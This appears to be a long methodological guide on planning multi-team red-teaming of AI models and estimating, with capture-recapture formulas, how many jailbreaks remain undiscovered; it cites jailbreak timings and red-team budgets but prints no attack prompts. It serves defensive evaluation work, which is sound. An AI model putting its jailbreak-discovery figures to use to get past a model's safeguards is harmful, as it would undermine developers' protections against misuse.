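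The percentage of pairs on which two judges agree is a poor measure of their agreement, because almost all pairs are clearly different flaws. If only 8 of the 1,600 pairs between the two teams match, a judge who called every pair different would be right 99.5% of the time. Suppose one judge matches 9 pairs and the other matches 8, with 7 in common. They agree on 99.8% of all pairs, and kappa is 0.82, but they agree on only 7 of the 10 pairs that either of them matched.

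The organisers can show how much the disagreement affects the estimate by calculating it both ways. Chapman's formula gives 209 flaws with only the 7 agreed matches, and 152 with all 10, assuming that each of the 10 is a separate flaw. They should publish this range beside the final estimate, because the usual margin of error covers only chance variation in what the teams found.

After measuring agreement, the judges discuss the pairs on which they differed and use the mitigation test for any they still disagree on. A judge model can provide a third opinion. It is most useful for finding matches that both human judges missed, since nobody can read 3,160 pairs with equal care.

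The judges also need a rule for chains of matches. Suppose team B's finding B1 matches both A1 and A2 from team A, but A1 and A2 don't match each other. The judges could treat all three as one flaw that both teams found, or as two flaws, only one of which can include B1. A sensible procedure is to describe each flaw in one sentence and compare every finding with that description instead of with the other findings. If no single description fits all three, the judges split the chain and put B1 with the finding it resembles more. The final table counts each flaw once for each team that found it, however many matching pairs it contains.

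### A second count with broader groups

Counting the overlap again at a coarser level shows how much the result depends on fine distinctions. The organisers could combine the 20 harms into 5 families, which with 25 techniques makes 125 possible groups. The judges assign every finding to a group, and the overlap is the number of groups in which both teams found something. If the judges missed 2 matches at the finer level, this count wouldn't change as long as the group labels were right.

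If the 200 flaws were scattered over the 125 groups at random, about 100 groups would contain at least one. Each team would find flaws in about 34 groups, and about 14 of those groups would be the same for both teams. From these figures, Chapman's formula estimates that 81 groups contain flaws. The estimate is too low mainly because groups with several flaws are easier to find. Counting groups instead of individual flaws therefore makes the chance of discovery more uneven, although it makes matching more reliable. Averaging 81 with the main count's estimate of 186 would make no sense, because one is a number of groups and the other a number of flaws.

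### Fixing the rule before the lists are open

The organisers must settle both levels and the wording of the rule before anyone sees the results. In the invented example, reasonable people could defend an overlap of 6 or 10, which would give estimates of 239 or 152. A developer who has already seen both estimates will find it easy to believe that the borderline pairs match. This can happen without any cheating, because each decision looks reasonable by itself.

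Before the blind phase begins, the organisers should seal the rule and the lists of techniques and harms in the same way as the findings.

Some findings will still fit none of the examples. The judges can then add to the rule, as long as they don't yet know the overlap and apply the new wording to all the findings, including those already matched. If somebody wants to change the rule after the count, the organisers should publish the estimate under the original rule as the main result and report the revised estimate separately, with the reason for the change.

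## Choosing the number of teams, the hours and the safeguards within a budget

Every safeguard uses money or hours that the teams could otherwise spend finding flaws. To decide which ones to include, the organisers first need to know how precise the estimate has to be, because that determines how many flaws each team must find. The teams' time is usually the largest cost.

### How precise the estimate will be

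The standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the truth. For Chapman's formula, it is the square root of this variance:

Var(N̂) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]

In the invented example, this gives a variance of 41 × 41 × 32 × 32 / (81 × 10), or about 2,125, so the standard error is about 46. The rough 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate of 186, is 95 to 276. The top of the range is almost three times the bottom, even though nothing went wrong in the exercise.

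The table shows what happens if both teams find fewer or more of the 200 flaws. It assumes that a team needs 200 hours to find 40 flaws, and that each flaw it hasn't found is equally likely to turn up in any hour.

| Flaws found by each team | Hours per team | Expected overlap | Estimate | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 | 2 | 146 | 63 | 23 to 269 |
| 40 | 200 | 8 | 186 | 46 | 95 to 276 |
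| 60 | 320 | 18 | 195 | 30 | 136 to 254 |
| 80 | 460 | 32 | 198 | 20 | 158 to 237 |

Finding 80 flaws takes 2.3 times as long as finding 40, because the team increasingly runs into flaws it has already found. The design in the first row is too small to be useful. Its range starts at 23, which makes no sense because the two teams would already know of 38 flaws.

Tyers, in *Mark-Recapture Sample Size, Robson-Regier*, says that two samples of equal size are most efficient. A moderate imbalance does little harm, though. If one team finds 60 flaws and the other 20, the standard error of the estimated total is about 50, compared with 46 if each team finds 40.

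These ranges are rough because the overlap affects both the estimate and its standard error. If the overlap happened to be 12 instead of 8, the estimate would be 128 with a standard error of 24, and the range of 82 to 175 would miss the true total of 200. Over many repeats of the example, the range would include the true total about 86% of the time, not 95%.

Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, in *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap*, found the same problem in simulations. They also applied the formula to suicides reported by two Cambodian newspapers in 2012, where one paper reported 106, the other reported 64, and 12 appeared in both. The variance formula gave a range of 300 to 769 suicides, while a method that repeatedly redraws the counts from the estimated population gave 360 to 941. The variance formula is good enough for planning, but organisers should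 expect the real uncertainty to extend higher.

### How many flaws each team needs to find

The fisheries statisticians Robson and Regier proposed three standards of accuracy in 1964, and the textbook chapter *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* still recommends them. An estimate should fall within 50% of the truth for a preliminary survey, 25% for management decisions and 10% for research, each with 95% probability.

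For a model with 200 equally findable flaws, two equal teams would each need to find about 41 flaws to meet the first standard, 71 to meet the second and 115 to meet the third. The invented exercise, in which each team found 40, only just counts as a preliminary survey. The textbook warns that even moderate accuracy often requires marking half or more of the animals, and tells ecologists to do this calculation before they start.

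The calculation requires a guess at the total number of flaws, which is what the exercise is meant to estimate. A rough guess is enough, but it should be on the high side. If the organisers plan for 200 flaws and 71 findings per team, but the model has 400 flaws, the estimate's margin of error grows from about 25% to about 45%.

A small expected overlap is a warning that the estimate may be biased. According to the textbook, Chapman's formula is nearly unbiased if at least seven marked animals turn up in the second sample. If there are 200 flaws, each team must find about 37 for the expected overlap to reach seven. An organiser whose budget is too small for that should consider not making an estimate.

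### Simulating the exercise first

A simulation can test a design for the price of an afternoon's work. For the simplest case, recapr, a free package for the statistical programming language R, can draw thousands of estimates for any assumed total and list sizes. A red-team organiser will usually want to write a slightly longer program that follows these steps:

1. Create 200 imaginary flaws, and give each one a detection probability for each team.
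2. For every flaw and team, use a random number to decide whether the team finds it.
3. Add the mistakes that seem likely, such as two missed matches or three leaked findings.
4. Apply Chapman's formula, record the estimate and the decision it would lead to, and repeat 10,000 times.

The important output is how often the organisers would make the right decision. Suppose the developer uses the 57% rule from software inspection to decide when to stop testing, and the right decision in the invented example is to continue. If each team finds a random 40 flaws, about 97% of the estimates fall between 119 and 335. Despite this very wide spread, the decision is right about 99% of the time, because the developer would stop only if the overlap were 14 or more.

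If instead 40 of the flaws are easy to find and 160 are hard, the estimate is typically about 100, the teams appear to have found almost two thirds of the flaws, and the developer wrongly stops more than four times out of five. Doubling both teams' hours raises the simple estimate only from 100 to about 120. More hours make an estimate more precise, but they are a slow and expensive way to remove this kind of bias.

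### Two teams or four

Studies of software inspection offer the best evidence on how many teams an exercise needs. Briand and colleagues treated an estimate as usable if its median error was within 20% of the true number of defects. With two or three inspectors, three of the main estimates had median errors well outside that range.

| Model behind the estimate | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
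|---|---|---|
| Equal defects, equal inspectors (M0) | −36% | −28% |
| Equal defects, unequal inspectors (Mt) | −45% | −34% |
| Unequal defects, equal inspectors (Mh, jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

Other estimates had smaller median errors but were sometimes far too high, in one case 15 times the true number. For most models, the errors shrank quickly as the number of inspectors rose to four and changed little after that. The jackknife had a fairly small median error with four inspectors, but its individual estimates still varied a lot.

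A red-team organiser can't fix a low two-team estimate by applying a correction factor from last year's exercise. Briand and colleagues tried scaling up estimates that were usually too low by the typical error in past inspections, but this didn't work. With two inspectors, scaling up the jackknife estimate almost quadrupled its variance. Estimates for the worst documents remained too low, and those for documents with little error became too high.

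El-Emam and Laitenberger reached a more favourable conclusion about using two inspectors. They simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 conditions, always with 30 defects, and varied the mix of easy and hard defects, how much harder the hard ones were, and the inspectors' abilities. They then checked whether each estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting the document, and compared the results with the usual industry practice of never reinspecting. With the 57% rule, Chapman's formula did better than that practice in 39 conditions, tied in one and did worse in eight. With a stricter 70% rule, it did better in 44.

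Never reinspecting is an easy policy to beat, however, when two inspectors have missed most of the defects. It is then almost always wrong, so any method that sometimes calls for a reinspection will do better. With the 57% rule, Chapman's formula led to the right decision less than half the time in 29 of the 48 conditions, which is worse than tossing a coin. It was right at least 70% of the time in only eight conditions, and in all eight the inspectors had done so well that never reinspecting was at least as good. El-Emam and Laitenberger say there is much room for improvement, and they find it awkward that some decisions were correct only because the estimates were so scattered.

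The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Briand and colleagues tested whether the estimated number of defects was accurate, while El-Emam and Laitenberger tested whether using the estimate to decide on reinspection was better than never reinspecting. An estimate from two inspectors is usually inaccurate, but it can still lead to the right decision when the true number of defects is far from the threshold for reinspection.

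Both studies used documents with at most 30 defects, so part of the error came from very small overlaps. In one simulated condition, where each inspector had an 18% chance of finding a given defect and the expected overlap was about one defect, Chapman's formula had a median error of −33%. In the invented red-team example, with 200 flaws and a 20% chance of finding each, the median error is about −7%. But having more flaws doesn't correct for some being harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues found that the median error hardly improved once a document had 12 defects.

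More teams also improve precision. For k independent teams that each find a share p of equally findable flaws, the standard error is approximately

√( N / [1/(1 − p)ᵏ + k − 1 − k/(1 − p)] )

With 200 flaws and p = 0.2, this gives standard errors of 57 for two teams, 31 for three and 21 for four. The figure for two teams is higher than 46 because it is for the simple estimate, without Chapman's correction. Two teams with 400 hours each use as much team time as four teams with 200 hours each and find the same 118 flaws, but the standard error is 25 instead of 21. Using four teams therefore gives a slightly more precise estimate, and it also lets the organisers compare overlaps within and between methods.

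### What red-teaming costs

The time needed to find one flaw can range from minutes to hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the team there took about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards with an attack that was already public, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Within a single model, attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms. Across the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

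These are times for finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. The next flaw may take more or less time, but the figures still help with planning. A team needs 200 hours to find 40 flaws at five hours each, but less than seven hours at 10 minutes each. At the faster rate, judging the findings takes more of the budget than producing them. Organisers should therefore budget separately for each kind of harm.

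Major developers use far more hours of red-teaming than the invented exercise would. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that GPT-5 underwent about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025, enough for 25 teams to work 200 hours each. At least three outside groups still reported jailbreaks within a day of the release, and two of those groups used four prompts or fewer.

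Much of the spending has since moved from people to computers. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed $1 per hour. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to find vulnerabilities in the company's other systems.

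All the estimates below assume that skilled testers cost $150 an hour, which is an invented rate. At that rate, a flaw that takes five hours costs $750. That is more than the larger standard bounty at DEF CON, $500, and far more than the $11 to $165 per bug that AI agents cost in the Windows study.

### What the safeguards cost

Keeping the teams apart means paying to find some flaws more than once. Four independent teams that each find 20% of the 200 flaws produce 160 findings of 118 different flaws, so 42 findings, or 26%, are repeats. At five hours each, the repeats take 210 hours and cost $31,500.

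If the teams shared findings and spent those 210 hours searching at the same rate as before, they would find about 17 new flaws rather than one for each of the 42 repeats, because the remaining flaws are still hard to find. They could do better if they also shared techniques, and a pooled phase after the lists close recovers some of that benefit. The repeats also show which flaws the developer should repair early, because attackers will probably soon find a flaw that three teams found separately.

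Delayed repairs can be a more serious problem than duplicate findings. If findings arrive evenly over a four-week blind phase, the developer learns of each flaw an average of two weeks after a team finds it, except in emergencies. In a longer programme the delay would be hard to justify. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) gives the testing period for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty as 28 April to 27 July. Holding reports until the end of that period would make the average delay about six and a half weeks. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced, mitigated and retested jailbreaks as reports came in.

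An overlap exercise therefore works best before release, when delaying a repair exposes no users. For a released model, the organisers should keep the blind phase short and exclude any harm for which even a two-week delay is unacceptable.

Judging is the largest cost after the teams' time. If two judges each spend half an hour on every finding, including the reruns, 80 findings cost $12,000 and 160 cost $24,000. Wei and colleagues had experts audit only a sample of the reported vulnerabilities to estimate the rate of false positives. Organisers could check the unshared findings this way and reduce each team's total by the estimated share of false positives. They should still check every shared finding, because a single mistake there can change the estimated number of flaws by 20 or more.

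Storing the logs costs almost nothing. If each of four teams makes 20,000 attempts of about 2,000 tokens, all the text comes to less than a gigabyte. Labelling costs much more. Having people label every conversation would take about 133 hours and cost about $20,000. If an AI model does the labelling and a person checks a tenth of the results, the cost falls to about $2,000.

The cost of the random stream depends almost entirely on how much effort goes into searching each cell of the test grid. For 1,000 cells, 20 automated attempts per cell at 3 cents each would cost about $600, while an hour of a skilled tester's time per cell would cost $150,000. An AI agent with a budget of $10 per cell would cost $10,000, which is a reasonable compromise. Writing the grid and checking the hits by hand might add $10,500.

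### Three designs

The table prices three versions of the exercise. The amounts are invented, but organisers can replace them with their own quotes.

| Item | Minimum | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams, 200 hours each | $60,000 (two) | $120,000 (four) | $120,000 (four) |
| Frozen target with daily checks | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Flaw definition, matching rule and trial run | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
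| Blind phase | $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Judging | $12,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Attempt logs | $3,000 (unlabelled) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Random stream, 1,000 cells | None | None | $20,500 |
| 20 planted flaws | None | None | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$91,500** | **$168,500** | **$201,000** |

With the minimum design, the teams find 72 flaws and the estimated total is 186, with a rough range of 95 to 276. This design can show that the teams have probably missed a lot, but not that they have missed little, because easy flaws, shared tools and leaks would all make the estimate too low. The developer therefore shouldn't rely on an estimate that only 10 flaws remain.

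In the middle design, the teams find 118 flaws and the standard error falls to about 21. With two teams on each of two methods, the organisers can also see whether the methods find different flaws. They could report a total to within about 20%, as long as they say that it excludes flaws that are hard for every team to find.

The full design checks that last condition. The random stream should find about 8 of the 82 flaws that the four teams missed, which gives a second estimate of 200 with a standard error of about 27. This second estimate is less precise than the one from the four teams, but it would still average 200 in the version with 40 easy and 160 hard flaws, provided the stream detects the hard flaws in the cells it probes. If both estimates are low and the teams found most of the planted flaws, the developer has reasonable evidence that few flaws of the kinds in the grid remain.

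Using AI agents lowers these budgets considerably. The most successful model in the Windows study cost $37 per bug. At that rate, 160 findings would cost about $6,000 instead of $120,000, and the middle design would cost about $54,500, most of it for judging and safeguards. But AI agents tend to find the same flaws, so four automated teams are a poor substitute for two automated and two human-led ones. An organiser who uses only agents should spend part of the savings on the random stream.

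### Which safeguards to buy first

Some of the best safeguards cost nothing extra: running the teams over the same dates, paying them a fixed fee, giving them the same definition of a flaw, and asking on the report form where they heard of each flaw. The table ranks the others by value for money and gives an example, from the invented model, of what can happen without each one.

| Rank | Safeguard | Cost | What can happen without it |
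|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blind phase | $3,000 | Ten leaked findings cut the estimate from 200 to 111 |
| 2 | Definition and matching rule | $4,500 | Four false matches cut it from 186 to 128 |
| 3 | Unlabelled attempt logs | $3,000 | Teams that searched different areas give 500 instead of 200 |
| 4 | Frozen target | $9,000 | A filter update between the two teams gives 400 when 160 flaws remain |
| 5 | Random stream | $20,500 | Easy and hard flaws together give 100 instead of 200 |
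| 6 | Two more teams | $77,000 | Teams with opposite strengths give 457 instead of 200 |
| 7 | Planted flaws | $12,000 | No measure of how many known flaws the teams find |

The blind phase has the highest priority because it costs little and because, once a team has read another's reports, no analysis can reliably recover what that team would have found alone. The matching rule is almost as important, since every estimate depends on it.

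Logs rank above the frozen target, even though they prevent no errors, because they cost little to save and can't be recreated later. The labelling can wait until someone has a reason to pay for it. The frozen target would rank first if the teams worked one after the other or the developer expected to change its filters during the exercise. Freezing the model costs very little if the organisers can download and run it themselves.

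The random stream ranks above two extra teams because it is much cheaper and deals with a bias that extra teams may share. Adding it to the minimum design brings the total to $112,000, and the stream's estimate is more precise than the one from the two teams' overlap. The two extra teams also find 46 more flaws, so an organiser who would have paid for that testing anyway should rank them higher. If the stream's probes are too weak to find hard flaws, the stream drops to the bottom of the list.

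Planted flaws are the lowest priority, because an estimate based on 20 of them is imprecise and may also be biased. They are more useful for checking that the teams report what they find. Five simple ones would be enough for that and would cost about a quarter as much as the 20.

### When to skip the estimate

The textbook that recommends Robson and Regier's standards also warns ecologists to know why they need an estimate of abundance before they begin, because such estimates have no value in themselves. Organisers of a red-team exercise can check whether they need an estimate by writing down what the developer would do if it were 80, 200 or 400. If the developer would do the same thing in each case, the estimate isn't worth paying for.

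An estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered can change how the developer repairs the model and whether it runs a second round of testing. If the teams know of 72 flaws and only 10 more remain, it is sensible to repair them one by one. If another 128 remain, repairing the known flaws would remove just over a third of the total, and retraining the model or redesigning a filter may be the better choice.

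It is less useful when the likely answers are close to the decision threshold. In an example from recapr's documentation, two samples of 100 have about a 90% chance of ruling out a population of 500 or more if the true number is 325. If the true number were 400, the chance would fall to about one in three. A developer who needs to tell 400 flaws from 500 would have to pay for much longer lists of findings.

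The organisers could instead spend some of the money on finding more flaws. A plain exercise with the same two teams, one judge per finding and none of the safeguards would cost about $66,000, which is $25,500 less than the minimum design. That difference would pay for about 155 more hours of testing and for judging the results, which would reveal about 20 new flaws. The organisers have to decide whether knowing roughly how many flaws remain is worth leaving about 20 of them unfound.

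A multi-team exercise to measure overlap usually isn't worth running on a model that testers can still break in 10 minutes. The developer already knows the model has plenty of flaws and should fix the obvious ones before paying anyone to count the rest. A small budget is also a reason not to run one, since two or three shared findings are too few to support a useful estimate.

The textbook advises ecologists to use relative measures of abundance whenever those are enough, because they are much cheaper than a full count. Similarly, a developer that only wants to know whether a new version has fixed old problems can rerun the known attacks on it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and added new rounds of automated red-teaming. Rerunning old attacks can't reveal new kinds of flaw, but it measures the effect of repairs without requiring overlap between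 teams' findings.

For the most severe harms, the number of flaws may hardly matter. Davies's team has broken every model it has tested, and a single universal jailbreak can be enough for an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon. If the developer would withhold the model because of one such flaw, it should spend the money looking for one. Estimating how many remain is worth paying for only after a long search has found none or the developer has repaired those it found. Even then, the developer would learn more from the random stream than from the overlap between two short lists.

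## Analysing the overlap table and reporting what it supports

Once the judges have matched the findings, the organisers can count how many flaws each combination of teams found. Several standard formulas use these counts to estimate the total number of flaws, but their estimates differ, ranging from 176 to 277 for the invented four-team exercise in this section. Anyone who picks a formula after seeing the estimates will be tempted to pick a convenient one, so the organisers should write an analysis plan before they open the lists of findings.

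### What the plan has to fix

| Item | Entry for the invented exercise |
|---|---|
| Findings that count | Those that passed the reproduction test, without planted flaws or flaws that leaked |
| Main result | Chao's lower bound, with a 95% interval |
| Second estimate | The first-order jackknife |
| Assumption about dependence | No links between teams except that some flaws are easier for everyone |
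| Checks | Five comparisons, each with a result that counts as a failure |
| Reason to withhold the estimate | Fewer than seven flaws found by two or more teams |
| Decision | Test again unless the known flaws are at least 57% of the upper end of the interval |

The assumption about dependence needs a written justification. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that every estimate of this kind assumes something about how the unseen members of a population relate to the seen ones. The counts can't be used to test that assumption, and two models that fit them equally well can give very different totals. They argue that analysts who can't justify any such assumption should not publish an estimate. Red-team organisers can justify theirs by describing the blind phase and the tools each team used.

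Kaur also recommends registering the harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. Writing the analysis program at the same stage and testing it on simulated counts makes bugs much easier to fix impartially, because nobody yet knows which way a fix would move the real result.

### Chao's lower bound

In the invented exercise, teams A and B use one method and teams C and D another. They find 120 distinct flaws.

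| Number of teams that found the flaw | Flaws | Which teams |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | A 22, B 19, C 18, D 21 |
| Two | 28 | AB 7, AC 4, AD 3, BC 4, BD 4, CD 6 |
| Three | 9 | ABC 2, ABD 2, ACD 3, BCD 2 |
| Four | 3 | ABCD 3 |

The statistician Anne Chao published a formula in 1987 that needs only the number of known flaws S, the number of teams k, the f₁ flaws that one team found and the f₂ flaws that two teams found:

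N̂ = S + [(k − 1) / k] × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here it gives 120 + 0.75 × 80² / 56, or about 206 flaws, of which the teams missed 86.

We can see where the 86 comes from by taking each team in turn, sorting the flaws by how many of the other three teams found them, and averaging the results.

| Average over the four teams | This team found it | This team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one other team found it | 14 | 60 |
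| No other team found it | 20 | Unknown |

The number of flaws that all four teams missed is unknown. Of the flaws that exactly one other team found, the average team found 14 and missed 60. It also found 20 that no other team found. If flaws that no other team found were just as easy to find, the average team would have missed about 86 of them (20 × 60 / 14), and these are the flaws that all four teams missed.

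But flaws that all three teams missed are probably harder to find than flaws that one of them found, so a team will miss more of them for each one it finds. If it misses ten for every one it finds, 200 flaws remain unseen and the model has 320 in total. Because some flaws are harder to find than others, 206 is a lower bound on the total, not an estimate of it.

Chao and Colwell (2017) show in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that the formula's estimate is close to the true total only if the unseen flaws are about as easy to find as those found exactly once. Differences in difficulty among the commonly found flaws don't affect this. In this example, their formula gives a 95% interval of 167 to 276 flaws. Unlike the rough ranges used for planning, this interval's lower end can't fall below the number of known flaws.

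The interval allows for chance, but not for flaws that are much harder to find than the rest. Suppose 10 of the 80 single-team flaws belong to a group that each team has only a 1% chance of finding. The group would have to contain about 260 flaws to produce 10 findings, and the model would have more than 400 in total. The table of counts would look the same. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) shows this problem more generally, with three different distributions of capture probability that fit the same data equally well but imply very different unseen populations.

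For four teams, the first-order jackknife adds three quarters of the flaws found by only one team to the known total, which gives 120 + 0.75 × 80 = 180. *Estimating Species Richness* (2011) also describes a second-order version, which also uses the number of flaws found by two teams and gives 211 here.

Briand and colleagues preferred the jackknife for software inspections, which is a good reason to report it. But with four teams, the first-order jackknife estimate cannot exceed 1.75 times the number of known flaws, and in this example it falls below Chao's lower bound. If the two disagree, Chao's bound is the better main estimate to report because it is clearer which way it errs.

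That direction is clear only if nothing has artificially reduced the overlap. In the earlier crossed design, where each method was strong on one type of flaw, the expected counts give a "floor" of 222, although there were only 200 flaws. False findings also raise the floor, and the effect is larger because the formula squares the number of flaws that only one team reported. If 10 of the 80 single-team flaws turned out not to be real, the floor would drop from 206 to 176. The judges should therefore check single-team flaws particularly carefully.

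### Checking for design faults

The first check is the overlap for each pair of teams.

| Pair | Overlap | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same method) | 14 | 137 |
| C and D (same method) | 14 | 128 |
| A and C | 12 | 154 |
| A and D | 11 | 175 |
| B and C | 11 | 157 |
| B and D | 11 | 164 |

All six estimates are below 206, as expected if some flaws are easier for every team to find. The pairwise overlaps are close together. If every pair had an expected overlap of 12, at least one would fall outside the range 6 to 18 by chance in about 6% of exercises, so that range is a reasonable threshold for the plan.

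An overlap far above the range for one pair of teams suggests a leak, a shared tool or a tester who worked for both. If a pair's overlap is far below the range, the two teams may have searched different areas. If one team has a low overlap with all the others, the organisers should look at its reports first, because it may have submitted many false findings or described real ones in a way the judges didn't recognise.

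Next, the organisers compare pairs that share a method with pairs that don't. The average overlaps here are 14 and 11.25, a gap that chance could easily produce. A gap like the earlier one, 12.5 against 3.5, would mean the methods find different kinds of flaw, and the organisers would then have to estimate each kind separately.

The third check repeats the whole calculation with each team left out in turn. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) credits this method to the epidemiologists Hook and Regal, who called it internal validity analysis. The last column of the table shows what the results would be if team B had copied 15 findings that only team A had made.

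| Teams in the calculation | Chao's bound | Chao's bound after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 206 | 157 |
| Without A | 180 | 233 |
| Without B | 202 | 202 |
| Without C | 194 | 136 |
| Without D | 178 | 128 |

Without a leak, the results from leaving out one team at a time differ by only 24. They are all a little below 206, partly because the floor tends to rise as more teams search. After the leak, removing either A or B raises the result above 200, while removing C or D lowers it. This pattern shows that A and B are the linked pair, and their overlap would also have risen from 14 to 29. The test is unlikely to detect a leak of two or three findings, and it cannot detect a weakness that all four teams share.

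Planted flaws can expose a weakness that all the teams share. If the teams found 120 natural flaws and 12 of the 20 planted ones, the estimated total is 120 × 20 / 12 = 200 natural flaws, which is close to the floor. Teams that find 60% of all flaws could easily find anywhere from 8 to 16 of the planted ones, so chance alone could move the estimate between 300 and 150. If they found 19, the estimate would be 126, far below the floor, and the planted flaws were probably too easy. If they found only 4, the organisers should search the attempt logs for the other 16. Any that the teams triggered but didn't report suggest poor reporting, and any they never triggered were either too hard or outside the areas they searched.

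The last comparison is with the random stream. Suppose it samples a tenth of the test grid and finds 9 new flaws. The estimated total is then 120 + 9 / 0.1 = 210, with a standard error of about 28. If it found 20 new flaws instead, the estimate would be 320, well above the interval for Chao's bound, probably because many flaws are hard for all four teams to find.

With only 2 new hits, the estimate would be 140. In that case the stream itself is the most likely source of the problem, and the organisers can check it against the 120 known flaws, of which it should hit about 12. If it hits 4, its probes are too weak, or the attacking agent refused some cells and somebody counted the refusals as passes. If it hits the expected 12, the floor may be too high because of false findings or missed matches.

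If the random-sampling stream works properly and its estimate still differs from the one based on overlap, the stream's estimate is more trustworthy, because random sampling makes the stream independent by design, as Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Capture-Recapture Approach to Facilitate Causal Inference for a Trial-eligible Observational Cohort*.

### What two teams leave unknown

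With two teams, the organisers can't compare pairs or leave a team out, but they can still calculate how much the total depends on assuming independence.

In the main example, team B found 8 of team A's flaws and missed 32, so the odds that it found one were 8 to 32. Among the flaws team A missed, team B found 32 and missed an unknown number u. The *odds ratio* divides the first odds by the second:

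odds ratio = (8 / 32) / (32 / u)

Solving for u gives

u = odds ratio × 32 × 32 / 8 = odds ratio × 128

An odds ratio of 1 means that the teams' findings are independent, and El-Emam and Laitenberger derive the ordinary two-sample formula by setting the ratio to 1. If the ratio is above 1, each team is more likely to find a flaw if the other team found it.

| Odds ratio | Flaws both teams missed | Total |
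|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 136 |
| 1 | 128 | 200 |
| 2 | 256 | 328 |

The organisers cannot measure the odds ratio without knowing u, the number they are trying to estimate. All three rows of the table match the known counts of 8, 32 and 32 exactly. A larger exercise with two teams would make those counts more precise, but the odds ratio would still be unknown.

The invented examples from earlier steps help to show which values are realistic, because their true totals are known.

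| Earlier example with 200 flaws | True odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Teams with opposite strengths | 0.3 |
| Teams with the same strengths | 2.2 |
| Ten leaked findings | 3.3 |
| 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones | 3.8 |

By this standard, a range from 0.5 to 2 is rather narrow, because unequal findability alone can push the odds ratio well above 2. For two general-purpose teams, a range from 1 to 4 is easier to defend, and it gives totals from 200 to 584. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting such a range instead of a single number, and widen it further to allow for chance. The width of the range accurately reflects what two lists can establish.

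Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how to argue for a range. They estimated civilian deaths in the Kosovo war from four lists that named 4,400 people. Two of the lists came from interviews by separate organisations, which covered similar regions and did not try to include or avoid each other's witnesses. Treating those two lists as independent gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths.

However, one of the organisations had chosen where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list might be more likely to appear on the other. Allowing for this dependence with an odds ratio of about 1.4 raised the estimate to 12,942. The original analysis gave 16,941, using an assumption about all four lists together that is much harder to interpret.

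### Log-linear models

With three or more teams, analysts often try to estimate the links between teams from the data. A *log-linear model* predicts the logarithm of each count in the table based on which teams found those flaws, with an extra term for each group of teams whose findings may be linked. Four teams produce 15 counts, but a model with every possible term has 16 unknowns, so analysts usually leave out the term that links all four teams. They then fit many versions of the model and choose one by its AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms.

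For the invented four-team table, the simplest version treats the teams as independent and estimates a total of 176 flaws. The most flexible standard version multiplies together the eight counts of flaws found by exactly one or three teams, then divides by the product of the seven counts of flaws found by exactly two or four. This gives an estimate of 157 unseen flaws and a total of 277.

That second estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the data, because six of the counts it uses are 3 or less. If team D had missed one of the three flaws that all four teams found, the estimate would rise from 277 to 473, while Chao's bound would stay at 206.

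Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) make the more basic objection, in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, that a good AIC score doesn't support a model's prediction for the unseen cases. AIC measures how well the model fits the counts in the table, and those counts contain no information about the missing one.

In their simplest example, 250 people are on both of two lists, 500 are only on the first and 250 are only on the second. The model with the best AIC relies on the coincidence that two of these counts are equal. It predicts that the number of people on neither list equals the number only on the first, 500, which gives a total of 1,500. If people on the first list were 1.5 times as likely as others to be on the second, the true total would be 1,875, but the three known counts would be the same.

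They also simulated 1,000 sets of three lists from a population of 5,000. When AIC was used to choose among all 127 possible models, it selected the same model 798 times, with an average estimate of 3,040. When the choice was limited to the eight standard models, it selected a different model 996 times, with an average estimate of 8,053. In real data on HIV infections in Iran, models whose AIC scores differed by one point gave totals from 2,600 to 41,922.

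A second criticism is that the standard models can produce only a few of the totals that fit the data. Four lists allow 113 standard models, but in a four-list study of HIV in Italy, Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of plausible assumptions that no log-linear model could represent.

Wesson, Jewell and colleagues (2023) are less pessimistic in *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection*. They simulated a population of 1,000 people under five patterns of dependence between lists. Choosing a model by AIC usually worked well in three of them. In a fourth, where the lists were strongly linked and some overlaps were close to zero, the model selected by AIC in 93% of runs overestimated the population by an average of 9.7 billion people. The three successes don't really answer the objection, because at most one pair of lists was linked in each. The standard models can represent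 that pattern, but an analyst with real data wouldn't know it was the right one.

Wesson and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of estimate, which is sensible as long as nobody treats agreement between them as proof. For a red-team exercise, a log-linear model is best used as a supplementary analysis. Organisers who use one should publish the estimated total from every model they fitted and explain what their preferred model assumes about the unseen flaws.

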